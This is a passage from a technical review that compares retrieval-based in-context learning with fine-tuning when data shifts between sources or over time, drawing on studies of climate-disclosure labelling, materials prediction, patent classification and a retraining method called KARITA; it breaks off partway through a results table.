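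On the four shared models, dense retrieval retained 0.24 of its gain and LoRA retained 0.26, so most of the apparent difference between them came from the choice of models. Retained gain also depends on the baseline. Measured against prompts with only the category names, dense retrieval retained 0.54 and LoRA with short definitions retained 0.48. These figures are higher because both gains then include the benefit of the definitions, which transferred well.

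An older kind of fine-tuned classifier, a ClimateBERT model trained on the report paragraphs, showed a similar drop, from 71.0 on reports to 64.8 on the showcase set. ClimateBERT's *Model Card for distilroberta-base-climate-tcfd* warns that the model was trained on paragraphs and may do badly on sentences, so the difference in length may explain part of the drop.

### When similar text has a different label

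Similarity retrieval relies on passages with similar text usually having the same label. One showcase sentence describes a company that has been testing its portfolio against energy scenarios since 2016. The sentence is labelled Strategy because the TCFD counts resilience under climate scenarios as part of strategy.

Suppose a new passage belongs under Strategy, and the retrieved examples include a report paragraph about stress tests, labelled Risk Management. The nearest Strategy example is a long account of new products. The prompt then includes the right category, but the Risk Management example is worded more like the new passage. If the passage had come from a company report, the store would be more likely to contain a close match labelled Strategy, which could outweigh the Risk Management example.

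Li and colleagues tested this explanation in two steps. They first checked whether retrieval omitted the correct category more often after the change of source, and found that it didn't. Dense retrieval omitted it for 10.4% of report paragraphs and 11.2% of showcase passages, while TF-IDF omitted it for 10.1% and 8.9%.

They then put two examples from each category in every prompt and separately varied how similar the correct-category examples and the other examples were to the new passage. The results below are changes in accuracy, in points, averaged over two 8-billion-parameter models and both retrievers.

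| Change to the prompt | Reports | Showcase set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similar examples from the correct category | +16.7 | +9.5 |
| Similar examples from other categories | −9.2 | −10.2 |
| Both, as in ordinary retrieval | +7.6 | −0.7 |

Good examples helped much less than before, while misleading ones did about as much harm. The two effects roughly cancelled on the showcase set, which would explain why retrieval did no better there than using no examples. But the test used only 56 passages from each collection. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in benefit runs from 1.9 to 12.8 points, and the harm from misleading examples could have changed by several points in either direction.

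Other work supports the idea that models rely on the labels of close matches. *Z-ICL* (2022) calls this the copying effect, and reports that wrong labels in the prompt hurt performance more when the examples closely resemble the test item. Close matches often have a different label from the test item; in *Ambiguity-Aware In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023), only 30.9% of the examples chosen by similarity shared the test item's label.

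In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much of retrieval's benefit comes from those labels. One task was to classify reports of political violence in Pakistan, on an ordinary split. Retrieved examples raised the score of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 54.8 to 77.4 in weighted F1, which averages over categories in proportion to their size. A majority vote over the same examples' labels, without a language model, achieved 93% of that gain. When the team changed labels on the retrieved reports but not the text, the score fell to 45.5, even though the prompt still contained the correct definitions.

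### A theory of which shifts hurt retrieval

Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, give a mathematical account of the problem for tasks with two labels. Let η_P(x) be the probability that an item x has label 1 in the population behind the store, and η_Q(x) the same probability in the population of new items. The store is a reliable guide at x if

(η_P(x) − ½) ÷ (η_Q(x) − ½) ≥ κ

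for some positive number κ. This means that both populations favour the same label and that the store's preference is at least κ times as strong. Let ε be the largest share of new items for which the store is not a reliable guide, and let λ limit how much more or less common any kind of text is among the new items than in the store. Then, for any classifier,

excess error on new items ≤ ε + (λ/κ) × excess error on items like those in the store

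where excess error means error above the lowest rate that any classifier could achieve.

If only the text changes, ε is zero and κ is 1, so retrieval can still approach the best possible accuracy with enough examples and a large enough store. If similar texts get different labels, more examples reduce only the second term. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method learning only from the store, whether by retrieval or fine-tuning, can guarantee an excess error below ε/2.

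This suggests that the different labelling of the two climate collections did more damage than the difference in style, but the theory can't confirm this. It treats the language model as a simple vote among neighbours. It also assumes that the store contains texts similar to every new one, which may not hold when one collection has long paragraphs and the other has single sentences. A real language model also brings some information about climate reporting from its training. Definitions add more outside information, which may be why they could help where labelled reports could not.

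Zhu and colleagues tested the theory on sentences that many people had rated as positive or negative, often disagreeing. The task was to predict one person's ratings. Examples retrieved from that person's past ratings easily beat random ones from the same set. As the team added more of other people's ratings to the store, retrieval got worse, and random examples from the person's own ratings eventually beat it.

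Those random examples came from the target person, whereas Li and colleagues drew theirs from the old source, so the theory doesn't explain why theirs still helped. Perhaps eight fixed paragraphs mainly show the model what the categories look like, without pushing it towards a particular answer for each passage. But random examples aren't dependable either, since they lowered scores in all twelve comparisons on the political texts that Mishra and colleagues studied.

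### Definitions instead of examples

Li and colleagues tested four levels of definition, each of which added to the one before. The scores are averages over all eleven models.

| Definitions in the prompt | Reports | Showcase set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Category names only | 55.3 | 60.8 |
| Short official descriptions | 58.5 | 64.3 |
| The 11 recommended disclosures added | 58.5 | 66.6 |
| 27 detailed criteria added | 55.4 | 66.4 |

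The extra detail can help, as it did with the sentence about energy scenarios. Qwen3-32B put that sentence under Risk Management when given short descriptions, but correctly chose Strategy when given the 11 disclosures, one of which mentions resilience under climate scenarios. More detail can also mislead the model. With short descriptions, it correctly labelled a report paragraph about a carbon fund run by the Queensland government as Strategy, but with longer ones it switched to Metrics & Targets. Li and colleagues attribute the error to the paragraph's dense carbon vocabulary.

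However, the showcase set may favour prompts that include definitions. The TCFD chose those documents to illustrate its 11 recommended disclosures, so a prompt containing the disclosures comes close to describing how the labels came about. Definitions might help less on press releases, which nobody selected for that purpose.

Definitions can also be specific to one source. Li and colleagues wrote a new set of definitions from 80 labelled report paragraphs and kept it to 270 words, the same length as the version with the 11 disclosures. On four models, the new definitions scored 63.8 on reports, compared with 56.3 for the official ones, but on the showcase set they scored 63.8, compared with 66.3 for the official ones. The new definitions seem to reflect how the report annotators applied the categories.

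Fine-tuned models probably learn the same habits. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Calamai, Balalau and Suchanek (2025) used a version of the report data with a fifth category for paragraphs unrelated to climate. Two small fine-tuned models scored about 69 in macro-F1, while GPT-4o-mini, without examples, scored 47.5. The team then read 503 of GPT-4o-mini's errors across many climate datasets and judged that 17% were annotators' mistakes and another 39% were debatable. They suspect that fine-tuned models do better partly because they fit such quirks in the labels, which would not help on a dataset labelled by other people.

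The LoRA models had never seen a definition in training, so Li and colleagues tried adding the short descriptions to their prompts at test time. This raised showcase scores for all four models, by 0.4 to 2.4 points. On reports, it slightly lowered two models' scores and raised the other two.

Definitions may help less when the meaning of a category changes. Mishra and colleagues attached each definition to a different category name and checked whether models followed it. On news reports of protests, Mistral-7B followed the new definitions 11% of the time and kept to the original labels 56% of the time. LoRA training made both models favour the original labels more on all three datasets, and in five of the six cases it did not reliably make them follow definitions more. Examples were more effective if someone relabelled them. On reports of violence, new definitions with old examples scored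 37.0 against the new labels, while the same examples with updated labels scored 73.9.

### Swapping the two collections

Before any adaptation, the models scored 64.3 on the showcase set and 58.5 on reports with short definitions. That left less room for improvement on the showcase set, which could have made every method look worse at transferring. To check this, Li and colleagues kept each test collection fixed and compared adapting the models on the same collection with adapting them on the other one. They tested retrieval with four models and LoRA with two. The scores are macro-F1.

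| Method | Test collection | Adapted on same collection | Adapted on other collection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TF-IDF retrieval | Reports | 63.9 | 58.7 |
| Dense retrieval | Reports | 65.1 | 58.0 |
| LoRA with short definitions | Reports | 71.7 | 61.5 |
| TF-IDF retrieval | Showcase | 76.7 | 70.6 |
| Dense retrieval | Showcase | 74.9 | 73.2 |
| LoRA with short definitions | Showcase | 74.9 | 69.9 |

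Adapting on the same collection as the test was better in all six comparisons. Results on the showcase passages therefore still had room to improve, and the losses occur whichever collection comes first. The showcase pool had only 351 passages, against 800 for reports, which may explain part of its loss on reports but makes its advantage on the showcase set more impressive.

The data could inflate that advantage, because up to five showcase sentences come from each document and share its label. A search among showcase passages might therefore find another sentence from the same document as the test sentence. Li and colleagues removed seven duplicated texts from the LoRA test but don't describe keeping each document's sentences together.

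The study also uses only one pair of collections, because Li and colleagues knew of no other public pair with these four labels. Neither collection was divided by date, so the results don't show what happens when the same kind of report comes from a later year.

### Table rows with outdated labels

Some evidence about shifts over time comes from models that predict one column of a table from the others, such as a flat's price from its size and location. For these models, retrieval means finding past rows that resemble the new one.

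*TabDivER* tested a remedy for retrieval drift that picks a more varied set of rows instead of only the nearest ones. On six industrial datasets in which the test rows come after the training rows, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 85.9% for TabDPT, which normally uses the nearest rows, and from 84.4% to 85.0% for TabPFN-v2, which has no search of its own. It fell slightly for the other two models, TabICL and LimiX. The same method improved all four models by 1.0 to 2.6 points on 72 ordinary classification tasks, so varied examples seem to protect only weakly against outdated labels. The paper infers the role of outdated labels from these scores and doesn't test it directly.

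*Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (Cai and Ye, 2025) provides more direct evidence that recent rows matter. Researchers using these datasets usually reserve the latest rows before the test period for validation, which means choosing between versions of a model. This leaves a time gap between the training rows and the test rows. Cai and Ye instead split the same earlier data at random, so that some of the latest rows could be used for training, and kept the test rows the same. Retrieval-based models improved more than any other kind, although part of the overall improvement came from better validation rather than fresher rows. These models are small networks built for tables, and a language model that can read a date in a retrieved document might cope better with old cases.

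## Materials: how close a precedent has to be

Fresh records can also help with new materials, but the benefit depends on whether any of them describes a closely related material. Zhang and Tsuda (2026) measured this in *Verified experience improves materials prediction with large language models* by adding cases to a language model's store of past cases one at a time.

The MatMemBench benchmark has 22 tasks from 13 public datasets. Some involve predicting a property of a crystal, such as its bulk modulus (how strongly it resists compression) or its band gap (the energy an electron needs before it can carry current). Others involve predicting the starting materials of a synthesis, the order of its steps, or the size of the pool of molten metal in laser printing. The model, Qwen3.8-27B, answers up to 48 questions per task, 942 in all. The benchmark reveals the true outcome after each prediction,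 roughly as a laboratory would, though laboratory results arrive later and with more noise.

Zhang and Tsuda compared several ways of using the same model, including these four:

- Model alone: the prompt contains no past cases.
- Fixed library: a search adds similar records from the training data, and the library never changes.
- Growing case store: the system also saves each question with its true outcome, and later searches can find it.
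- MatRecall, the full memory system: it also saves the model's prediction, the error, the evidence used and a short lesson, and the model can request further searches.

They also ran a specialised predictor on each task, trained for that task alone and never updated.

### How much the stored outcomes added

The tasks use different units, so Zhang and Tsuda calculated the percentage improvement on each task and took the median. By this measure MatRecall was 61.7% better than the model alone, 14.5% better than the fixed library and 4.5% better than the growing case store. It beat the model alone on all 22 tasks, the fixed library on 17 and the growing case store on 14. The table shows results for five of the tasks. Lower values are better in the first three rows, and higher values are better in the last two.

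| Task | Model alone | Fixed library | Growing case store | MatRecall | Specialised predictor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bulk modulus, error in GPa | 42.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 | 22.4 | 15.8 |
| Formation energy, error in eV per atom | 0.527 | 0.231 | 0.256 | 0.196 | 0.026 |
| Melt-pool length, error in μm | 672 | 278 | 172 | 92 | 174 |
| Starting materials, F1 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
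| Product of a solid-state reaction, accuracy | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

On most tasks, the fixed library produced most of the improvement. In a separate run, a version of MatRecall that saved only the cases and their true outcomes came within 0.4% of the full system, so the elaborate records added little.

MatRecall beat the specialised predictors on 11 of the 22 tasks, mostly in synthesis and processing. It lost on all five crystal properties to ALIGNN 2.0, a neural network that works directly with the positions of atoms. The two nearly tied on magnetic moment, but MatRecall's error on formation energy was more than seven times as large as ALIGNN 2.0's. Geometry seems to explain much of ALIGNN 2.0's lead. When Zhang and Tsuda constructed a target that depended only on atomic coordinates, MatRecall's error was 0.238, compared with 0.024 for a model built on geometric features.

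None of the specialised predictors is a fine-tuned language model, so the count of 11 doesn't settle whether retrieval beats fine-tuning. Apart from ALIGNN, they are mostly ensembles of decision trees and nearest-neighbour rules. Three of MatRecall's wins came against nearest-neighbour rules, which are a simple form of retrieval. MatRecall also had more evidence, because it received the true outcomes as it went along. With the fixed library, which contains only training records, the language model beat the specialised predictors on just five tasks.

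### With and without a case from the same group

A second run of 654 questions bears most directly on class shift. The datasets group many of their records, for example by chemical system, and 15 of the tasks had several questions from the same group. Zhang and Tsuda compared MatRecall with a baseline that could choose its own searches but search only the fixed library. MatRecall's median gain over this baseline was 4.1% on questions when the store held no earlier case from their group, and 20.2% when it held at least one.

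Those figures come from shuffled questions. When each group's questions came one after another, the gains were 4.4% and 20.0%, so it made little difference whether the related case was the last one stored or an older one.

Four fifths of the benefit of a growing store therefore seems to depend on having a case from the right group. The comparison is a bit rough, since the first question from a group differs from the later ones, and large groups supply more of the later ones. The fixed library was also available throughout and may have contained related cases, so the 4% is the value that cases from other groups added beyond the library.

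### New groups after the feedback stops

Zhang and Tsuda then froze the memories from the 942-question run and asked 429 new questions on 14 of the tasks. None of the new questions came from a group in those memories. MatRecall beat the model alone on 12 tasks. It beat the fixed library on nine, including all five crystal properties, where its errors were 7.6% to 34.8% lower.

The scores on these 14 tasks give a median gain over the fixed library of about 9% in the original run and 6% on the new groups. This fits the idea that more distant cases help less. But most tasks had only 32 new questions, and "new" here means absent from the frozen memory. The fixed library may still have contained materials from the same groups, so this is a much weaker test than withholding a class from every source of evidence.

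Retrieval sometimes made predictions worse. The error in predicting the temperature of a heating step was 145°C for the model alone, 191°C with the fixed library and 194°C with MatRecall, although both retrieval methods had lowered this error in the original run. The fixed library also reduced accuracy on the products of solid-state reactions from 41% to 31%, a difference of three questions.

For some properties, MatRecall's frozen cases did not help without the library. The error on bulk modulus was 32.1 GPa for the model alone, 33.8 GPa with only the frozen cases added, and 13.5 GPa with both the cases and the library. A few dozen cases are unlikely to include a crystal with a similar structure, but the training data in the library often will.

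### Cases from a different task

A precedent can also be close in subject but come from a different task. To test this, Zhang and Tsuda gave the model a frozen memory from another task, either a related one or an unrelated control. Band gaps calculated by two methods, mBJ and optB88, formed one related pair, and formation energy and bulk modulus formed the other. Each task in a pair served as the related task for the other. The table below shows errors, and its first column is the baseline that searches only the fixed library.

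| Property to predict | No stored cases | Related task | Unrelated task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formation energy, eV per atom | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.148 |
| mBJ band gap, eV | 0.540 | 0.333 | 0.474 |
| optB88 band gap, eV | 0.279 | 0.224 | 0.493 |
| Bulk modulus, GPa | 13.3 | 13.8 | 18.4 |

Zhang and Tsuda emphasise that related memories lowered the error by 13.0% to 54.6% relative to unrelated ones. The largest reduction is partly due to the unrelated memories increasing the error. On the optB88 band gap, related memories reduced the error by only about 20% compared with having no memories. On bulk modulus they gave no benefit, although the first figure in the bulk modulus row comes from a slightly different set of questions. On four other targets, involving phases, crystal symmetry and synthesis, the choice of memory made almost no difference.

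Without the fixed library, cases from another task could make the model much less accurate. When given past cases of bulk modulus, it predicted formation energy with an average error of 22 eV per atom, compared with 0.59 for the model alone. Bulk moduli are often a hundred GPa or more, while formation energies are usually a few eV per atom at most, so the model probably copied the scale of the numbers in its prompt.

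### Choosing what counts as similar

Jiang, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested several definitions of similarity for planning how to make inorganic crystals. Their system, PIRAG-LM, draws on the recipes of 13,820 crystals, mostly published before 2021. They asked it how to make 47 materials reported between 2021 and 2026, and counted an answer as correct if it named the right method, such as a solid-state reaction or high-pressure synthesis.

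PIRAG-LM finds precedents with three measures of similarity:

- Chemical: 31 numbers that summarise the elements in the formula, such as their average electronegativity and how much it varies.
- Structural: 256 numbers from a neural network that has learned how atoms interact, which describe the surroundings of each atom.
- Thermodynamic: mainly how far the crystal's energy lies above that of the most stable combination of phases with the same composition, with some structural information added.

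Each measure supplies the five nearest crystals along with their recipes.

| Precedents in the prompt | Correct method |
| --- | --- |
| None (model alone) | 72.1% |
| Chemical | 62.8% |
| Thermodynamic | 76.7% |
| Structural | 79.1% |
| Two measures | 83.7–86.0% |
| All three | 87.2% |

The model did worse with precedents chosen by chemical similarity alone than with no precedents, probably because this measure depends only on the formula. Diamond and graphite, for example, would get identical descriptions because both are pure carbon, yet making diamond usually takes high pressure or a special deposition process. A search by formula can therefore return five recipes for an easily made relative, and their agreement looks like strong evidence for the wrong method. The same problem appeared in the chemistry study, where precedents with the wrong reaction template could make results worse than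 having none, and in the climate study, where precedents with similar wording had a different label.

A second measure can retrieve recipes that disagree with the first set, which may lead the model to compare them. Adding measures also increases the number of precedents, from five with one measure to as many as fifteen with three, and Jiang and colleagues did not test the two effects separately. In Zhang and Tsuda's study, varying the number of retrieved cases from two to twelve changed the median score by less than 3%, so variety may matter more than number.

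The differences come from very few materials. The scores for the model alone and for one or two measures correspond to whole numbers out of 43 materials, not 47. On that basis, the drop with chemical similarity is four materials, and the gap between the best pairs and all three measures is too small to be meaningful. The language model may also have been trained on some of the 2021–2026 papers.

Jiang and colleagues report 94.0% on another 1,000 materials, which come from all years and are absent from the store. The lower score on later materials, 87.2%, may reflect the passage of time, but it comes from only 47 materials and has a standard error of about five points. They give no score for the model alone on the larger set, so we can't tell how much of retrieval's gain remained.

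Two of the later materials were thin films made by sputtering atoms onto a surface, but PIRAG-LM wrongly suggested methods for making solid blocks because nearly all its recipes were of that kind. Jiang and colleagues then added 201 thin-film recipes and directed thin-film questions to them, which corrected both answers and raised the score to 91.4%. They chose the addition after seeing the errors, so the new score isn't an independent test, but it does show how someone can fill a known gap without retraining.

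In another case, PIRAG-LM suggested a pressure of 0.01 GPa for a hydride that chemists had made at 150 GPa. Its thermodynamic measure used energies at ordinary pressure, which are little help in judging a compound that forms only under extreme pressure.

Measuring similarity across every available feature can still produce poor matches. *MOTIF* (2026) describes a predictor without a language model that searched this way and matched compounds from distinctive chemical families to unsuitable neighbours. Choosing features more selectively reduced the share of predictions off by more than 0.2 eV from 15.3% to 11.8%.

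### How strongly closeness predicts success

Similar examples can help far more than random ones. *oMeBench* (2025) tests whether models can work out the steps of an organic reaction. Random solved examples lowered GPT-5's overall score from 23.6 to 23.0, while examples of similar reactions raised it to 46.9. All seven models in this comparison did much better with similar examples than with random ones.

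*Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) reports a much weaker relation. Seven recent models were given between 30 and 1,000 random examples and predicted properties of molecules, such as how readily they dissolve in fat. On data that the models had not memorised, the median rank correlation between a molecule's similarity to its closest example and the size of the error was −0.21 with 30 examples and −0.12 with the most. (A value of −1 would mean that a closer example always went with a smaller error.) Random examples rarely include a very close match, so the study provides little evidence about how much one would help. It does show that models can do well without one. With 30 examples, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was more accurate than every conventional method trained on the same molecules, probably because it had already learned a good deal about the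 properties.

### Fine-tuned language models on new formulas

*MSP-LLM* (Noh, Na and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison with fine-tuned language models, which the other materials studies lack. The models had to name the starting materials for compounds whose exact formulas were absent from training. GPT-4o-mini got 69.8% right on its first answer after fine-tuning, and between 54.9% and 60.5% with 20 to 100 examples in the prompt. The prompts used ordinary worked examples rather than close precedents retrieved for each compound, so similarity retrieval might have narrowed the gap.

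Retrieval did better on a harder task, in which both the starting materials and the full sequence of steps had to match the published recipe. Copying the recipe of the most similar known material gave a correct first answer 5.8% of the time, compared with 4.1% and 4.8% for two plain ways of fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. But the fine-tuned models more often had the right recipe among their first ten suggestions, in 12.7% and 16.1% of cases compared with 10.8% for retrieval. A more structured form of fine-tuning, in which the model first identified the class of material and restated the starting materials, did best on both measures, with 6.7% for the first answer and 23.2% for the first ten.

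The new formulas were probably similar to some in the training data, because even a slight change in the proportion of one element makes a different formula. The Qwen version of the structured model predicted the right starting materials for 71.0% of compounds on a random split and 71.9% on the split with new formulas. Noh and colleagues did not withhold whole families of materials or later years, which would have left a fine-tuned model with fewer similar compounds to learn from.

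## Patents: subject codes across technologies, offices and years

Research on patents compares fine-tuning and retrieval more directly than the materials studies do, because one team ran both on the same pool of dated documents. Patent offices in Europe and the United States label inventions with the Cooperative Patent Classification (CPC), a hierarchy of technical subjects. In the code F42B, which covers explosive charges and fireworks, F is the section, F42 the class and F42B the subclass. The usual task is to predict all of a patent's subclasses, typically two, from its title and abstract.

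The CPC has over 600 subclasses, which vary widely in size. USPTO-70k, a standard collection of about 70,000 US patents, has 6,272 training patents under G06F (digital data processing) but only four under C12L (which includes cellar tools). A method that needs many examples of each subject will therefore do badly on many subclasses. Time matters too, because new technologies often appear first in small, unsettled categories. USPTO-70k uses patents from 2006–2017 for training, 2018 for choosing settings and 2019 for testing, so its time shift is mild. Its rare classes do appear in training, but with few examples.

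### Encoders and language models on US patents

In *Large Language Models for Patent Classification*, Emer, Lippi and colleagues (2026) compared language models with fine-tuned encoders, smaller models that read a text and output a probability for each label. Their strongest encoder, BERT-for-Patents, had already learned from patent text, and they fine-tuned it in two ways. Ordinary training gives equal weight to every decision about whether a code applies. Rare-class training reduces the weight of easy decisions, such as ruling out cellar tools for a phone patent, and shows the model patents with rare codes more often.

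They used their main language model, Qwen3.5-9B, in five ways:

- Zero-shot: the prompt contains only instructions and the patent.
- Examples: the prompt adds two fixed training patents and two or three similar ones found by a search (the paper gives both numbers), all with their codes.
- Definitions: a search finds the 20 subclasses whose official definitions best match the patent, and the model may choose only from those.
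- Examples and definitions together.
- LoRA: the model trains on the labelled patents.

The table gives scores on the 2019 patents. Micro-F1 mostly reflects common codes. There is no separate score for rare classes for these models on US patents, but macro-F1 is a rough guide because it gives a rare code such as C12L as much weight as a common one such as G06F.

| Model | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
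| SciBERT, an encoder for scientific text | 43.9 | 5.9 |
| BERT-for-Patents, ordinary training | 59.2 | 20.8 |
| BERT-for-Patents, rare-class training | 61.6 | 41.0 |
| Qwen, zero-shot | 45.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen, examples | 52.5 | 32.0 |
| Qwen, definitions | 35.8 | 22.7 |
| Qwen, examples and definitions | 38.7 | 24.6 |
| Qwen, LoRA | 60.2 | 37.9 |

LoRA raised Qwen's micro-F1 about twice as much as examples did, and it also did better on macro-F1. The encoder with rare-class training beat both.

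Restricting Qwen to 20 candidate codes lowered its micro-F1 by 10 to 14 points. The same restriction lowered BERT-for-Patents from 59.2 to 44.9, so the problem was probably the list, presumably because it often left out correct codes. In the climate study, definitions could help partly because all four categories stayed available.

Retrieved examples mattered most for rare codes. On a sample of 2018 patents, replacing fixed examples with retrieved ones raised Qwen's micro-F1 only from 51.8 to 54.0, but its macro-F1 from 15.8 to 24.6. Using both kinds together gave the best macro-F1, 31.0. With no examples, Qwen's micro-F1 was 31.0 on that sample, compared with 45.5 on the test set. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so it is hard to say how much examples add in general. Examples also don't help every model. Google's Gemma4-12B gained 7.5 points from them on the test set, but three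 older models, including Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with examples than without.

Emer and colleagues conclude that encoders are better on common subjects and language models on rare ones. In one example, a patent for a "firework battery", a set of linked firework tubes, SciBERT classified the device as an electrical battery, while an earlier Qwen model correctly assigned F42B. SciBERT also added Y10T, a code for subjects carried over from the former US classification, and wrongly gave the same code to a patent on steel. Y10T was the third most common code in training, which may have made it a default guess.

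But the conclusion depends heavily on which encoder is fine-tuned for the comparison. With rare-class training, BERT-for-Patents had a higher macro-F1 than any of the language models. LoRA also doesn't seem to stop a language model's performance on a code from depending on how often that code appears in training. The rank correlation between a code's training frequency and the model's F1 on it was 0.29 for the LoRA model and 0.24 for the encoder.

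The encoder's 1.4-point lead over LoRA on micro-F1 is not very secure either. Four LoRA settings scored between 54.4 and 61.7 on the 2018 patents, so a different search over settings could have reversed their order. With the older Qwen-2.5-7B, LoRA lowered the score from 27.8 zero-shot to 14.6.

Retraining can also be fast enough to weaken retrieval's advantage with new cases. BERT-for-Patents took about 14 minutes to train in the ordinary way, compared with 13 hours for LoRA, and it labelled 10,000 patents in about a minute. Someone who receives new labelled patents every month could easily retrain an encoder each time.

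### The same models on European patents

Emer and colleagues then tested the models, without retraining, on 10,000 European patents from 2019–2022. This test combines a source shift with a time shift, because the patents come from a different office and from later years. Rare codes in the last column are the 20% of subclasses with the fewest US training patents.

| Model | Micro-F1, US | Micro-F1, European | Macro-F1, US | Macro-F1, European | Rare-code F1, European |
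| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-for-Patents, ordinary training | 59.2 | 53.1 | 20.8 | 20.2 | 0.0 |
| BERT-for-Patents, rare-class training | 61.6 | 58.2 | 41.0 | 39.0 | 18.0 |
| Qwen, examples | 52.5 | 48.0 | 32.0 | 27.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen, LoRA | 60.2 | 52.8 | 37.9 | 34.0 | 10.5 |

The encoder with rare-class training remained the best single model on every measure. LoRA still helped Qwen, but the LoRA-tuned model's micro-F1 fell by 7.4 points, the largest drop in the table. The encoder's lead over it grew from 1.4 points to 5.4. Both were trained on the same US patents, so the choice of model and training method can matter as much under shift as the choice between fine-tuning and retrieval.

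LoRA's lead over retrieved precedents shrank from 7.7 points to 4.8 in micro-F1 but grew from 5.9 to 7.0 in macro-F1. LoRA also scored more than twice as high on rare codes, although both scores were low. Retrieved precedents therefore gave Qwen no advantage on the subjects where fine-tuning had the least data to learn from.

The results for Europe include no zero-shot score, so we can't calculate the retained gain of either method. They don't include retrieved definitions either. The run with examples retrieved similar patents, but only from the US training set. A store with some recent European patents might have done better, as fresh records did in the chemistry study, but Emer and colleagues didn't try this.

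Some codes seem to depend on conventions that a model can't learn from a few examples. Section Y of the CPC contains extra tags for subjects that span several technologies, such as climate protection. On European patents with these tags, Qwen scored 16.2 with examples and 27.8 with LoRA, while the encoder scored 41.9.

The two kinds of model can also be combined. Emer and colleagues ranked patents by the encoder's highest probability for any code and sent those with the lowest probabilities to the LoRA model. The LoRA model received the encoder's answer and its 25 most likely codes, with their probabilities and any available definitions, and could correct the answer. On the least certain 5% of European patents, this raised micro-F1 from 26.4 to 39.9. On the whole European set, micro-F1 stayed at 58.2 and macro-F1 rose from 39.0 to 39.7.

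On US patents, the same procedure raised the score on the uncertain 5% from 29.8 to 37.8 but lowered the overall score from 61.6 to 61.4. Both can happen if the language model mostly adds codes, because adding codes raises micro-F1 only if the share of added codes that are correct exceeds half the current score. That threshold is about 15% for the uncertain patents and 31% for the whole set, so additions that are right a quarter of the time would raise the first score and lower the second. When the team sent 20% of the patents to the language model, the score on those patents rose by only 0.3 points.

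### Searching across technologies

Similarity retrieval can help only if the search finds suitable precedents, and patent searches do much worse across technological boundaries. In *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings*, Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026) tested how well 22 search models find the patents that a given patent cites, using 113,148 patents for technology that assists people with disabilities. Most of these models compare patents by their vectors, or embeddings. The measure, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when cited patents appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

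The team scored citations within a broad subject, such as mobility, separately from citations between subjects, such as mobility and vision. The models scored roughly 55% to 65% lower on citations between subjects. The best model's score fell from 0.188 to 0.082, and that of BM25, a standard word-matching method, fell from 0.146 to 0.055. Combining BM25 with embeddings left the gap about the same.

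Fine-tuning the embedding models didn't remove the gap either. It improved some searches within the collection they were tuned on, but often made the models worse at searching another public patent collection. A fine-tuned retriever can therefore have the same trouble with unfamiliar data as a fine-tuned classifier.

The 55–65% figure probably overstates the problem, however. At least 4,200 of the 7,501 patents that cite across subjects also cite patents within their own subject. Suppose a wheelchair patent cites ten other wheelchair patents and one vision aid. A search that returns the ten wheelchair patents has found ten of the eleven cited patents, but it would apparently score zero on the part of the test that counts only the vision aid.

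This shift also differs from withholding a class. The test concerns links between subjects that are all in the searchable collection, and it doesn't separate earlier years from later ones. A cited patent from another subject may not be a useful precedent for classification, since it may have different codes. But a new patent whose subclass is missing from the retrieval corpus would need a search across subjects, which the models handled badly.

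### Patents year by year

The European test can't separate the effect of time from that of a different office. Thomas and colleagues built a yearly patent test that could help, with 10,000 US patents per year from 2006 to 2024. As in the work by Emer and colleagues, models read the title and abstract and name up to seven subclasses.

They ran 19 open language models and variants on this test and 11 others, without retrieval or task-specific training. Across all 12 tests, a model's score in the previous year predicted its next score with an average error of 2.0 points, compared with 3.1 points for the average of all its earlier scores. They report no separate results for patents, so we don't know how quickly performance on CPC codes changes.

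The patent test also probably can't measure the harm from outdated labels, because Thomas and colleagues took each patent's current codes from a database released at the end of 2024. If an office had moved an invention to a new subclass since granting the patent, the test would use the new code. The test can still measure changes in wording and in the mix of subjects.

Their evidence on the direction of time comes from the small models they trained on single years of web pages, not from patents. For the same pair of years, performance fell more when a model was trained on the earlier year and tested on the later one than when the order was reversed. The same pattern appears in court decisions. Deployed models are used on text newer than their training data, which is the harder direction, so a test that mixes the two directions tends to understate the drop in performance.

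Recent training examples can reduce the loss. In another experiment, Thomas and colleagues used LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B to identify the type of weakness behind a software vulnerability. With the same number of labelled examples, training only on the latest year gave an average of 2.6 points higher accuracy on the next year than training on examples from all earlier years. Accuracy was higher with the latest year's examples in all 20 combinations of test year and number of examples. This is only one task, but it suggests that fine-tuning and retrieval can both benefit from recent examples.

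### Retrieving old documents to retrain a classifier

Sometimes nobody has labelled any recent cases. Liu and colleagues, whose classifier for computer-science abstracts did so much worse on 2021–2025 than on 1991–2010, designed a method called KARITA for this situation. It uses old labelled documents and new unlabelled ones, in four steps:

1. Find new documents that look unfamiliar. KARITA selects those on which the classifier is unsure, the 10% whose vectors lie farthest from the old documents, and the 10% with the rarest technical terms. The last score is the average of −log p(c) over the terms c in a document, where p(c) is the share of old documents that contain the term.
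2. For each selected document, retrieve the three most similar old ones, with their labels.
3. Replace terms in the old documents with synonyms, to bring their vocabulary closer to that of the new ones. The synonyms come from specialist thesauri and, except for the clinical notes, from GPT-4o-mini.
4. Train the classifier further on the altered documents, then repeat the process with the next batch.

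For example, if new abstracts use a newer name for an old technique, KARITA can put that name into a similar abstract from 2005 and keep the abstract's label. Liu and colleagues tested KARITA on hospital notes from 2008–2019, EU laws from 1958–2016 and the computer-science abstracts. The table shows micro-F1 scores.

| Documents | Old classifier on old documents | Old classifier on later documents | After KARITA | Classifier trained on later documents |
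| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical notes | 59.3 | 52.9 | 64.0 | 76.7 |
| EU laws | 81.1 | 64.5 | 73.7 | 86.1 |
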